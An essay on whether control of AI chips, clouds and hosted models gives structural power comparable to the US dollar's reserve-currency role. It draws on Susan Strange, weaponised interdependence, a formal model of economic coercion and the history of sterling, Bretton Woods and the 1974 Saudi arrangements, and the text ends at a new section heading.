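# Structural power over AI infrastructure and the lock-in of human dependence

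## Structural power, AI infrastructure and reserve currencies explained

Structural power is the ability to shape the rules others act under and the choices they have. AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, energy, models, software platforms and standards that people need to build and run artificial intelligence. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi checks its doctors' notes with an American company's model, which runs on American-designed chips in a data centre abroad. The model's developer, the data centre's operator and the United States government could each end the hospital's access without its consent.

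This example combines real elements from different places. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has worked with the American developer OpenAI on a tool that looks for errors in clinicians' notes and decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as a safety net. A randomised trial of it covered nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 clinics (Michigan Public, 2026). The power to cut off access is also real. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, another American developer, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg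 Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

A hospital's own government can also cut off its access to AI tools. That same month, Israel's Health Ministry blocked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the networks of government hospitals, citing cyber threats.

### Relational and structural power

The British political economist Susan Strange set out the theory of structural power in *States and Markets* (1988). She contrasted it with relational power, the power of A to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Germany had this relational power in 1940, when it made neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory. Structural power shapes the options B has before anyone presses for a decision. One of Strange's examples is Lloyd's of London, the insurance market through which small insurers pass large risks on to bigger ones. Anyone who needs such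 cover has to accept the way Lloyd's does things, although Lloyd's gives no orders. Strange calls this "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*).

Strange traced structural power to four sources, which the book calls structures:

- Security: who can protect people from violence, or threaten them with it.
- Production: who decides what people make, by what means and on what terms.
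- Finance: who can create credit, and so give others the power to buy without first having saved.
- Knowledge: who holds knowledge that others want, and who controls the channels through which it reaches them.

Strange pictured these as the faces of a pyramid, each touching the other three, with none of them permanently at the bottom.

AI falls mainly under Strange's production and knowledge structures. Chips and data centres are means of production. Models fit the knowledge structure well because Strange thought that power over knowledge often comes as much from denying it to others as from conveying it, and the owner of a model on a private server can deny anyone access to it.

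Other writers place AI infrastructure differently. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, argues that compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, is now a fifth structure, or more precisely the material base the other four increasingly rest on. Haggart and Germain (2025), in *Strangely inspired*, keep Strange's four but argue that knowledge now runs through the other three. Strange's own book suggests a more modest reading. It treats trade, energy and transport as secondary structures, important everywhere but shaped by the four primary ones, and AI infrastructure could be another.

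If compute is the base, whoever controls it should also gain power over security and finance. If it is secondary, whoever already holds power over security and credit will tend to gain control of compute. The order to Anthropic fits the second reading better, since a government citing national security overrode the models' owner on the day its letter arrived. But that is a single case, involving a firm within the government's jurisdiction.

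Strange's theory is much more useful for locating power than for measuring it. Haggart and Germain report the political economist Carla Norrlöf's objection that Strange offered no precise benchmarks and no compelling account of how the structures interact. Strange partly admitted this, writing that power derived from knowledge cannot be quantified.

### The layers of AI infrastructure

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, divides the AI supply chain into five layers: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. A finer division of the hardware, following *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026), makes it easier to see where one supplier could stall the rest of the chain.

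| Layer | What it does | Examples of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers lay out a processor's circuits, using specialised design software | Nvidia, AMD, Google |
| Lithography | Machines print the circuit patterns onto silicon with light | ASML |
| Fabrication | Factories turn silicon wafers into working processors | TSMC, Samsung |
| Memory | Stacked memory chips next to the processor feed it data fast enough | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron |
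| Data centres and cloud | Operators house, power and connect the chips, and rent out their capacity | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
| Models | Developers train general systems that others adapt to particular tasks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba |
| Software and standards | Programming tools and shared technical rules let the other layers work together | Nvidia, for its own chips |

Between memory and the data centre comes advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one component. Underneath everything lie electricity and refined minerals.

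Most of these companies help produce or install a single Nvidia accelerator, a processor built for AI work. Nvidia designs it, TSMC may fabricate the processor, and one of three companies supplies the memory, which TSMC's packaging process joins to the processor. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai then build the servers that a cloud company installs. A shortage at any of these stages can stop production at later ones, even when every other component is ready.

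This is why price is a poor guide to power over the chain, where the threat that matters is loss of supply. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observes that an upstream input often makes up so little of the final product's cost that a higher price for it barely matters. If an input accounts for one per cent of the cost of a server, doubling its price makes the server about one per cent more expensive. But if the input has no substitute, withholding it prevents the server from being built.

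Governments and firms make that threat in different ways. A government can refuse export licences, impose sanctions or restrict access to cloud computing. A firm can decide who gets scarce capacity, change its licence terms, or keep its software and interfaces proprietary. But nobody controls the whole supply chain. American chip designers rely on Asian factories, the factories rely on imported machines, and ASML, which makes some of those machines, relies on specialised optics and laser suppliers. They all depend on others, but some could hold out for much longer than others if they were cut off, which Marciniak calls asymmetric interdependence.

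### Hosted access and open-weight models

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends a request over the internet, and the provider runs the model and sends back the answer. The provider can cut off access at any time and can usually see the requests and answers. Anthropic could disable two models for all its customers in one evening because the customers had never had copies.

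The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can stop releasing new versions but cannot switch off copies already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio now run compressed versions of these models on consumer hardware, where cloud operators cannot monitor them.

Open weights remove the developer's control over a model but not the control held by chip suppliers and cloud companies. A hospital that downloads a model still needs processors to run it. If it rents them, it depends on the cloud company instead of the developer. Holding the weights also does not give a country the means to train the next model, which takes specialised hardware on a scale that few countries have. Marciniak similarly concludes that open-weight releases make the market as a whole more contestable but do not end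 the dependence on advanced chips and large clouds.

### What a reserve currency does

A reserve currency is one that foreign central banks hold and that people in other countries use widely for trade, lending and payments among themselves. The US dollar is the main one today. Central banks keep reserves to pay for imports and foreign debts in a crisis, and to buy their own currency when its value falls too fast. Private firms use the dollar to quote prices, pay and save. A Brazilian importer and a Korean exporter may well settle in dollars because more of their other trading partners accept dollars than reais or won. Each new user makes the currency slightly more useful to the next, which helps it keep its position without anyone enforcing it.

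Central banks hold much of their dollar reserves as US government debt. That demand helps the United States borrow cheaply and in a currency it issues itself. This financial advantage is called "exorbitant privilege", a phrase most accounts credit to Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, France's finance minister in the 1960s. Part of the advantage is a convenience yield, the return that investors give up to hold an asset that is especially safe or easy to use.

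The issuer of a reserve currency can borrow cheaply, but its power over the people who use the currency comes largely from the payment system. Dollar payments between two foreign banks commonly pass through banks under American jurisdiction, where the US government can observe or block them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this use of networks weaponised interdependence. A country could borrow cheaply for decades without ever blocking a payment. The comparison with AI mostly concerns the power to block, since a hospital that subscribes to a model pays its developer but does not lend it money.

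### Kinds of dependence and degrees of lock-in

"Dependence on AI" can mean the dependence of a country, a firm or a person, and what is true of one is often not true of the others.

A state depends on AI infrastructure when its public services, economy or defence need inputs that foreigners control. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) observes that almost every state other than the United States and China gets frontier AI, the most capable current models, through programming interfaces and cloud services, so continued access depends on the decisions of foreign firms and governments. Such a state can lose the best models for its cyber defence while attackers keep tools that are nearly as good. Widespread use does not prevent this because, as Ereli points out, a country's citizens may have AI while its government has no say over how others build it or whether they will withdraw it.

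A firm's contracts, software and working practices make it dependent on its AI supplier. That supplier may also be a rival, since the large technology companies rent out computing capacity and also sell their own models and applications.

A person's dependence on AI is a matter of skill and habit. A Kenyan clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public that without the AI tool, a child who turned out to need a specialist would have gone home. A trial comparing clinicians with and without the tool measures what the tool adds, but it does not by itself show how well someone who has relied on the tool for years would manage after losing it.

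The Israeli block cut off a hospital network's access to AI tools, but at least one of its doctors kept using them. Hadar (2026), in *Israel blocks hospital AI tools*, quotes a hospital physician who brings a personal laptop to work to get round the ministry's restrictions, and who reports preparing presentations in a third of the time and grant applications in a tenth. The physician did not use the tools for diagnosis, so the case is better evidence about paperwork than about clinical skill.

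Lock-in is a state in which leaving a supplier or technology is much harder than it was at the time of adoption. In its mildest form, leaving is only inconvenient. The June order left Anthropic's other models running, so a customer whose work did not need the two suspended ones could switch by changing a setting. Leaving is hard when, as Marciniak describes for chips, a replacement is nominally available but the buyer must rewrite software and retrain engineers to use it. It is practically impossible when no substitute could arrive before the damage was done, or when nobody remembers how to work without the technology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) draws the line between a tool and infrastructure at about the point where leaving becomes hard. By then, others have organised their practices around the technology, they need access to it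 to take part, and replacing it would seriously disrupt them.

The degree of dependence varies greatly with how much time the user has. A user's outside option is what they can still achieve after losing access. A clinic that loses its model overnight has only the outside option it had that evening, while a government with ten years can stockpile, subsidise and build. In Strange's account, the oil-producing states of the 1950s and 1960s drew so much revenue from foreign oil companies that expelling them seemed unacceptably expensive to most of those states, and Iran's experience in 1951 confirmed this. Later they learned the business, built up their finances with the royalties, and partly challenged the companies. These states gained ability while they were dependent. AI dependence would be harder to escape if people who rely on AI lose ability instead.

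### The claim under test

The claim is that whoever controls AI chips, access to leading models and the technical standards around them can set the terms on which everyone else works, as the issuer of the main reserve currency can. Whether this is true depends on how easily users can replace what the controller supplies, and on whether they become less able to do without it the longer they use it.

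The evidence varies widely in quality. Economic theory can be used to work out when a threat to cut someone off will succeed. The history of the dollar, and of governments using financial networks to coerce others, shows how one such position of power arose and how its holder benefited. Market shares indicate who could make the threat, although Akimitsu cautions that a concentration figure is informative only if the market's boundary lies where substitution is hard. Laws, contracts and technical documents show who has the right or the means to end access. The most direct evidence comes from actual cut-offs, from what users switched to afterwards, and from experiments that take AI help away from people who have grown used to it. This evidence is also the scarcest, because frontier models have been in wide use for only a few years.

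## Theories of how a central place in a network becomes power over others

### Hirschman on concentrated trade

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how ordinary commerce gives one country influence over another. His main case was Germany, which set out in the 1930s to dominate the trade of smaller and weaker states, as an essay in *American Affairs* recounts.

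The influence comes from a difference in size. Suppose a small country sells half its exports, worth 50 million dollars, to a large neighbour whose imports total 2.5 billion. If the trade stops, the small country must find new buyers for half its exports, while the neighbour must replace 2 per cent of its imports. Both lose the same amount of trade, but only the neighbour can credibly threaten to stop it.

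How badly the small country suffers depends on whether it can find those new buyers. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) tests Hirschman's idea on the world trade network, treating a country as dependent on a partner to the extent that it could not replace that partner as a buyer or seller. Whether a country runs a trade surplus with its partner is almost no guide to which of the two is stronger. Adding trade balances to the paper's regressions increased the explained share of the variation in power by a median of 0.001.

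Hirschman advised small countries to spread their trade, and devised an index to measure how far they had done so. Competition authorities now use a descendant of it, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each share and adds up the results. A country that trades equally with ten partners scores 0.10. If one partner takes half the trade and five others take a tenth each, the score is 0.30. The index measures only concentration, so two countries with the same score can be in very different positions if one buys wheat and the other buys jet engines.

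Trade can also make a country harder to threaten, which Hirschman called the supply effect. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in an essay on interest.co.nz, sees this effect today in governments that stockpile rare earths and seek self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Eichengreen adds that international financial markets were inactive when Hirschman wrote. They are now one of the main places where countries apply this kind of pressure. Unlike in goods trade, the country applying the pressure may be neither the buyer nor the seller.

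### Why networks grow hubs

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) deals with the case where two parties want to do business and both have to go through a third. It describes a network as nodes, such as banks or computers, with ties between them. A hub is a node with far more ties than most.

Networks often end up with a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes, even when nobody planned it. One reason is that newcomers prefer to link to nodes that already have many links. In the standard mathematical model, a bank with sixty partners is three times as likely as a bank with twenty to gain the next one, so small early leads grow. Others have further reasons to connect to a hub, because a service may become more useful as more people join it and a well-connected node gets more information from its partners. The companies that run networks also save money by sending traffic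 through a few central points.

Once a hub exists, a better rival can displace it only if users move together. Farrell and Newman use Facebook as an example. Someone who leaves for a more private service will find few friends there, so most people stay.

Internet traffic is clearly concentrated too, although the internet is Farrell and Newman's harder case because its designers meant it to have no centre. Data could travel by many routes, and in the 1990s people widely believed that no government could control it. Farrell and Newman report that about 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of the traffic between continents. They also cite a 2016 estimate, probably imprecise, that 70 per cent of the world's web traffic passed through northern Virginia, where Amazon has a large cluster of data centres.

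Most hubs are in rich countries, especially the United States, because American firms led the innovations behind the latest wave of globalisation. These firms were looking for profit and efficiency, and governments discovered only later that they could use the hubs to exert power over others.

### Legal reach, institutions and two kinds of power

In Farrell and Newman's account, a government gains power from a hub on its territory only if it has physical or legal reach over the hub and domestic institutions able to act. These institutions could include an agency with authority to issue orders, and laws that let the agency use that authority against foreigners.

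A government that meets both conditions can gain two kinds of power, though some governments have only one. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the network or penalise them for using it. The panopticon effect is the power to observe what passes through the network. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person could watch everyone else.

In finance, the United States and the European Union together could do both to users of SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries banks' payment messages. The EU would have struggled to do so alone, because it had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and needed its member states to agree unanimously.

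The United States used the internet extensively for surveillance but rarely blocked others' access to it. The National Security Agency collected data from technology companies and from the points where undersea cables come ashore. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, called this "a home game for us". But the government had few legal means of making American internet companies cut off foreign customers, and little desire to do so. Successive administrations thought that an open internet spread democracy and helped American business. They wrote exceptions into the sanctions on Iran so that technology companies could keep serving people there.

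AI now looks more like the finance case. The June 2026 order to Anthropic met both conditions, since the company was within American jurisdiction and the Commerce Department had the authority to act. Hosted models could also allow the panopticon effect, although the government would still need a legal way to obtain what the provider can see.

Farrell and Newman fairly describe their two cases as a plausibility probe. Because both networks have obvious hubs, the cases can show how hubs become useful to governments but not how often networks develop them.

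### The objection that dependence is mutual

Liberal scholars of international relations had expected nearly the opposite. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye accepted that the United States looked like a hub, but argued that other hubs existed and that the gaps between less connected countries would fill in over time. Nye also thought that states with entangled economies would hesitate to attack one another because an attack would also hurt the attacker. Anne-Marie Slaughter described a web with many paths between any two points, where power is the ability to work with others.

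Farrell and Newman answer that the important networks have become more centralised since then. Akimitsu adds a political reason why this centralisation might last, taken from the economist Luigi Zingales. A dominant firm is better able to gain political influence and has more reason to want it, and can then use it to protect its position.

The liberal view still holds for some markets. Farrell and Newman accept it for oil, which has so many sellers that no one can control access from a single point. The view also applies partly to AI hardware, where American designers need Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. But mutual dependence protects the weaker side only if cutting ties would hurt the stronger side soon enough to affect its decision.

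The liberals may also be right about the longer run. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They note that China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from suppliers. They think American power would be in greater danger if European allies left, since those allies control some of the hubs and could credibly build others.

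### What a hegemon can demand

A government that can cut someone off may still gain little by threatening to do so. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how much such a threat benefits the country that can make it, which the paper calls the hegemon.

In the model, every government first sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms. The hegemon then makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which they must meet its demands or lose the inputs it controls. Finally, the firms produce with whatever inputs they still have.

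A firm that accepts earns V, its inside option, less the cost T of what the hegemon demands. T might be a payment, the loss of a customer whom the hegemon dislikes, or a political concession. A firm that refuses pays nothing but works without the hegemon's inputs and earns V°, its outside option. It accepts only if

V − T ≥ V°

so the most that the hegemon can demand is V − V°. Suppose a bank earns 100 with American payment services and 70 with the domestic alternative. The United States can make demands that cost the bank up to 30. If they cost 31, the bank does better by refusing. A rich target with a good substitute therefore has little to fear, and the hegemon can gain power either by making its own service better or by making the alternative worse.

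In an earlier model by the same economists, *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), a hegemon can also combine threats, punishing disobedience on one matter by withdrawing both dollar payments and semiconductors. A government that controls only part of the AI supply chain may therefore have more power over AI users than its share suggests, if those users also need its banks.

The hegemon's choice of target also matters. A firm counts its own losses and ignores the harm its compliance does to the rest of its country, so it often gives in to less pressure than its government would. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, treat this as the advantage of pressuring firms. Pressuring the government instead loses some of this advantage but can reach firms over which the hegemon has little direct power.

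Pressure on a few firms can also affect others. The United States urged European companies to stop buying network equipment from China's Huawei. In the *Framework* model, such equipment is worth more to each user when others have it, so every company that drops it makes it less attractive to companies that the United States cannot pressure.

### Why economies of scale lead targets to retreat

Global systems become more useful as more people use them, which makes them both efficient and dangerous. In the 2026 coercion model, the American payment service improves as more banks around the world use it, and each country's home service improves as more of its own banks use it. Banks that move to the American service gain from its scale, but they leave the home service with fewer users, which makes it a worse fallback.

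A planner acting for the whole world would subsidise both services, because no single bank takes into account how its choice benefits others. The right subsidy is ξ/(1+ξ) of the price, where ξ measures how strongly a service improves with use. If ξ is 0.25, the subsidy is a fifth of the price. The hegemon follows the planner's rule for its own service, since a better service increases the profit it can extract. But it discourages use of the home services more than the planner would, because weak alternatives increase its power. The paper calls the result hyper-globalisation.

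Foreign governments anticipate this. In the simplest version of the model, the hegemon takes the whole gap between V and V°, so a country ends up with V° whether or not its banks use the American service. Its government can therefore do better only by raising V°. Suppose the home system would be worth 80 to the bank, instead of 70, if all the country's banks relied on it. The government's best choice is then to ban the American service, which raises V° to 80. Every other government does the same, so the global system collapses and the hegemon loses all its power.

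Over-insulation here means that each country protects itself sensibly, but together they lose benefits they could have shared. They would all have been better off if there had been no hegemon, since they would have kept at least some use of the global service. One country's retreat also makes the shared service less useful to those who remain, which encourages them to leave too.

Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that total retreat is an extreme result, which follows from the assumption that the hegemon takes everything. In their more general model, there is only a tendency toward retreat, and a government has no reason to intervene when its policies cannot improve its firms' outside options. The practical advice is to protect the few sectors where scale matters most and leave the others alone.

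A hegemon can prevent some of the retreat by limiting its demands. Suppose it commits in advance to take no more than 10 of the bank's 100. The country joins because it keeps 90, more than the 80 it would have by staying out, and the hegemon gets 10 instead of nothing. In the model, small enough demands restore use of the global service to the level it would have without a hegemon, and everyone is better off than under full retreat.

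Clayton and colleagues see international organisations such as the World Trade Organization partly as rules that a powerful country accepts because they keep others in its network. The model's weak point is its assumption that the hegemon keeps its promise, since the hegemon would gain by demanding more once countries have joined and let their alternatives decline. Clayton and colleagues suggest that both the United States and China have recently become less committed to the old rules, which may help explain why other countries are trying to reduce their dependence. A promise of continued access from an AI supplier, or from the government behind it, would have the same weakness.

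### How much power a market share gives

Clayton and colleagues also derive a measure that needs only spending shares and a few assumed numbers. They define power as the logarithm of a firm's profit with the hegemon's inputs minus the logarithm of its profit without them. For an input with no domestic alternative, their formula reduces to

power = [β/(1−β)] × Ω × [1/(σ−1)] × log[1/(1−ω)]

where the logarithm is the natural one and

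- β is the degree of returns to scale. They set it at 0.8, which means that a 1 per cent increase in total input costs cuts profit by about 4 per cent.
- Ω is the share of the firm's spending that goes on the input.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one foreign supplier's version can more easily replace another's.
- ω is the share of that foreign supply that the hegemon controls.

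If an input accounts for 2 per cent of spending and the hegemon controls 90 per cent of it, losing the hegemon's supply raises the input's effective price about nineteenfold when σ is 1.78, the value they use for finance. The effective price reflects how hard it is to do the same work with the remaining suppliers, rather than a posted price. Total costs rise by about 6 per cent, and profit falls by 21 per cent. If σ is 6, their value for goods and other services, the effective price rises by less than 60 per cent and profit falls by about 4 per cent.

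| Share of the input the hegemon controls | Power if σ = 6 | Power if σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.07 | 0.47 |

These are losses of profit, not of GDP. In the model, a country's income also includes earnings that the hegemon cannot affect, and with β at 0.8, profit can be as little as a fifth of that income. The 21 per cent loss of profit would then equal about 4 per cent of income.

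In the formula, the hegemon's power depends most on the share of supply it does not control, and rises by the same amount each time that share halves. Increasing its control from 80 to 90 per cent of supply therefore adds as much power as going from nothing to 50 per cent. Even small rivals can greatly reduce this power. If outside suppliers grow from 1 to 10 per cent of the market, the hegemon's power roughly halves, although it still looks dominant.

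The simple formula assumes that users can partly make up for a scarce input by using more of other things. This is doubtful for some AI hardware, since extra memory does not make up for a missing processor. The paper's fuller formula covers such cases. If firms had to use the input in fixed proportion to everything else, the same 90 per cent share at σ = 1.78 would give power of about 1.24, which corresponds to a loss of 71 per cent of profit.

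### American finance and Chinese manufacturing

The paper applies the measure to 2019, chosen because it came before the pandemic. It estimates the power of the United States and China, first with each acting alone and then with partners who join the threat. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Chinese one adds Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran.

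They find that American power relies heavily on finance and that Chinese power comes almost entirely from manufacturing. The table shows their average shares across target countries. The last two columns come from putting those averages into the full formula, which allows for domestic suppliers.

| Who makes the threat | Share of foreign finance | Share of other foreign inputs | Power over an average country | Part due to finance |
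|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 9% | 0.03 | 43% |
| American coalition | 78% | 54% | 0.18 | 40% |
| China | 5% | 12% | 0.02 | 10% |
| Chinese coalition | 5% | 16% | 0.03 | 8% |

Finance makes up 5 per cent of the average country's spending, yet it provides about two-fifths of American power, because substitutes are poor and the coalition controls most of the supply. The coalition is about seven times as powerful as the United States alone, so much of what people call American power depends on allies agreeing to take part. That should worry anyone in Washington who hopes to use AI chips the same way, since several key suppliers are in allied countries.

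Russia's case gives a rough idea of how quickly such power can shrink. After the sanctions of 2014, the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services may have fallen from about 93 to 84 per cent, and Russia came to rely less on foreign finance in general. Clayton and colleagues calculate that these changes roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia. But one of their sources shows hardly any decline, so they do not treat the evidence as conclusive.

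The elasticities are the weakest part of the estimates. They come from earlier studies, which differ widely, and the paper acknowledges that American financial power would quickly shrink if σ for finance were 3 or more. The main estimates also use broad categories that group chips with furniture and food, under goods and other services, so they cannot reveal a chokepoint in a single component. When the economy is divided into 45 sectors, more of the coalition's shares come close to 100 per cent.

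The estimates apply to the medium run, in which firms have time to rearrange their purchases but not to build a new industry. They are therefore too low for a hospital that loses its AI model overnight, and too high for a government with ten years to prepare. The economic model also takes the hegemon's position as given. *Economic Power in International Trade* criticises this assumption and looks for the origins of that position in the trade network itself.

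For AI, the model's most important omission is the loss of skill. In the model, a home service that has lost its users recovers as soon as they come back. Radiologists who have stopped reading scans unaided might take months to regain the skill, or might never regain it. The formula also treats σ as fixed, so a firm that has used a supplier for ten years can switch as easily as one that signed up last week. If people lose skill while they rely on AI, their outside option gets worse each year, but the measured power stays the same if market shares don't change.

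## What dollar history shows about how dominance arises and what it pays

The dollar is the best-recorded example of how a country reaches the position that Clayton and colleagues assume in their model. In 1913 Canada was probably the only country with significant official balances in New York. In 1944 governments rebuilt the world's monetary system around the dollar.

### How the dollar overtook sterling

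Before the First World War, the British pound, or sterling, was the leading currency but had real rivals. *The rise and fall of the dollar* (Eichengreen and Flandreau, 2009) cites estimates that London held 64 per cent of known official foreign exchange in 1899, against 15 per cent each for Paris and Berlin. By 1913 London's share had fallen to 48 per cent and Paris's had doubled to 31 per cent. Much of the French gain came from Russia, which borrowed heavily in France and kept large balances there.

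The dollar made its first international gains in trade credit. Exporters usually want payment when goods leave port, while importers would rather pay when they arrive. A bank can bridge the gap by guaranteeing the importer's promise to pay, which the exporter then sells for cash at a small discount. London dominated this business until the First World War. Flandreau and Eichengreen (2010), in *The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England*, find that traders moved to the dollar during the war and just after it, partly because the new Federal Reserve acted as market maker. It stood ready to trade these promises, so New York banks could count on finding a buyer. The American economy had already been the world's largest for decades, so its size alone had not been enough to draw traders to the dollar.

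Central banks' reserves are harder to trace, because between the wars the banks published their total foreign exchange but not its breakdown by currency. Eichengreen and Flandreau used the banks' archives to reconstruct that breakdown for some 80 per cent of the world's foreign exchange reserves. They found that the dollar overtook sterling in the mid-1920s and then pulled further ahead. Sterling regained first place after the United States devalued the dollar in 1933. For much of the period the two currencies shared the role more or less equally. These findings contradict the most widely cited earlier figures, from the economist Robert Triffin, who put sterling's share at about 80 per cent in 1928 and 70 per cent in 1938 but never explained the figures. They had implied that the dollar took the lead only after the Second World War, and that a currency can stay on top long after its country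 has lost its economic lead.

This is strong evidence against two common beliefs, that the world has room for only one reserve currency and that a currency which loses the lead never regains it. An earlier version of the paper also concluded that network effects do not apply to reserve currencies. That conclusion is less certain, because a few large holders can swing the world total. The Bank for International Settlements thought at the time that France was driving the growth of Europe's currency reserves in the late 1920s. When Britain devalued in 1931, the Bank of France lost so much on its sterling that the French government had to rescue it, and the bank then began selling its dollars too. *Drivers of Dollar Share in Foreign Exchange Reserves* (Goldberg and Hannaoui, 2026) finds that large holders can still dominate the total.

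A central bank can hold two currencies at once at little cost, but a trader quoting a price has to pick one. Network effects could therefore be weak for reserves and strong for payments.

### Gold and the Triffin dilemma

The interwar system had a weakness that later reappeared. At a conference in Genoa in 1922, governments worried that there was too little gold to back the world's money, and recommended that central banks hold foreign currency alongside gold. This worked as long as central banks trusted those currencies to keep their value in gold. They lost that trust after sterling's devaluation, and foreign exchange fell from 36 per cent of total reserves in 1929–30 to 8 per cent in 1932.

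The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 set up a similar system around the dollar. The United States promised to sell gold to foreign central banks at 35 dollars an ounce, and other countries fixed their exchange rates against the dollar. Britain was deep in debt and the United States held most of the world's monetary gold, so no other country could have credibly made the same promise.

In 1960 Triffin pointed out that the promise would become less credible the better the system worked. As trade grew, other countries needed more dollars, and they could build up their holdings only if the United States kept paying out more than it took in. But each of those dollars was a claim on American gold. Suppose the United States has gold worth 20 billion dollars. If foreign central banks hold 10 billion dollars, all their claims can be met. If they hold 40 billion, half of their claims would go unpaid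 if they all asked for gold at once, so each has a reason to ask first. The United States could stop supplying dollars and leave the world short of money, or keep supplying them and lose the world's trust. Economists call this the Triffin dilemma. President Nixon ended it in August 1971 by refusing to exchange any more dollars for gold.

The gold promise does not seem to have been the main thing keeping central banks in dollars. In 1977, after the promise had ended, the dollar still made up 85 per cent of their currency reserves, according to Wolf Street's *Status of US Dollar as Global Reserve Currency* (2025), a summary of International Monetary Fund data. American inflation seems to have done more harm to the dollar's share, which was down to 46 per cent by 1991, though no other currency had taken the lead. By the end of 2024 the share was back up to 57.8 per cent.

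Something other than gold was supporting the dollar after 1971. An essay in Historical Materialism recounts Strange's explanation that the United States still held structural power over security, production, finance and knowledge. A more popular explanation is that the United States replaced gold with oil through a deal with Saudi Arabia.

### The 1974 arrangement with Saudi Arabia

In the popular "petrodollar" story, the United States promised in June 1974 to protect Saudi Arabia, and the Saudis promised to sell their oil only in dollars. In June 2024 social media users claimed that this agreement had just expired after fifty years. Radio Free Asia's *Did a deal between Saudi Arabia and US to sell oil* reports that no such formal agreement is known to exist.

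On 8 June 1974 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a joint statement creating a commission to help Saudi Arabia with industry, trade, training, farming and science. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, set out the terms in *The U.S.-Saudi Arabian Joint Commission On Economic Cooperation* (1979). Under a further agreement in February 1975, the US government supplied advisers and technical studies, and the Saudis paid for them in advance through an account at the US Treasury. By September 1978 they had paid in 250 million dollars. The agreement ran for five years at a time and either side could end it with 180 days' notice, so it had no fifty-year term to expire. One of the commission's aims was to recycle petrodollars, the dollars that exporters earned from oil, and an assistant secretary of state told Congress that helping the Saudis invest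 would give them more reason to keep pumping. But these terms put no condition on the currency in which Saudi Arabia sold its oil.

The United States also made a secret deal with Saudi Arabia to finance US government debt. *The untold story behind Saudi Arabia's 41-year secret debt* (Wong, 2016) describes how Treasury Secretary William Simon flew out in July 1974, after an Arab oil embargo had quadrupled prices. The United States would buy Saudi oil and supply military aid and equipment, and the Saudis would put billions of their oil earnings into Treasury securities. King Faisal insisted that the purchases stay "strictly secret", in the words of a diplomatic cable quoted by History News Network's *Revealed*.

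The financial part of this account fits the older record well. In a second 1979 report, GAO investigators found that in 1974 the Treasury had offered Saudi Arabia a way to buy its securities outside the regular auctions, at the average auction price. It opened the same facility to other oil exporters in 1975 and then to all foreign central banks. From December 1974, official publications grouped several oil exporters by region instead of listing them separately. Former officials, including a former Treasury secretary, told the investigators that this secrecy was a condition of the Saudi purchases. The Treasury denied it and withheld the country figures, so the GAO could not settle the matter. According to Financial Advisor, Simon later told Congress that regional reporting was "the only way in which Saudi Arabia would agree" to use the facility.

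The money was useful to Washington but hardly enough to support a world currency. At the end of 1978 the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, together held 12.4 billion dollars of US public debt, or 1.6 per cent of the total. When the Treasury finally published Saudi Arabia's holdings in 2016, they were 116.8 billion dollars, which made the kingdom only the thirteenth-largest foreign holder (reported in Fortune). That was about 2 per cent of all foreign holdings, though the Saudis may have owned more through intermediaries in other countries.

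The story also gets the order of events wrong. Sellers had priced internationally traded oil in dollars since at least the 1920s, according to an essay reposted by BATR Daily Business Report (2014). The economist Paul Donovan, quoted in Ta Nea, says Saudi Arabia went on accepting sterling for some months after the June agreement. An informal understanding about pricing remains possible, but it would have preserved a practice that was already decades old. A later Treasury secretary, Michael Blumenthal, secretly persuaded the Saudis to keep OPEC's prices in dollars, according to some accounts, and some American records of the 1974 talks are still classified.

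### Why people keep using the dollar

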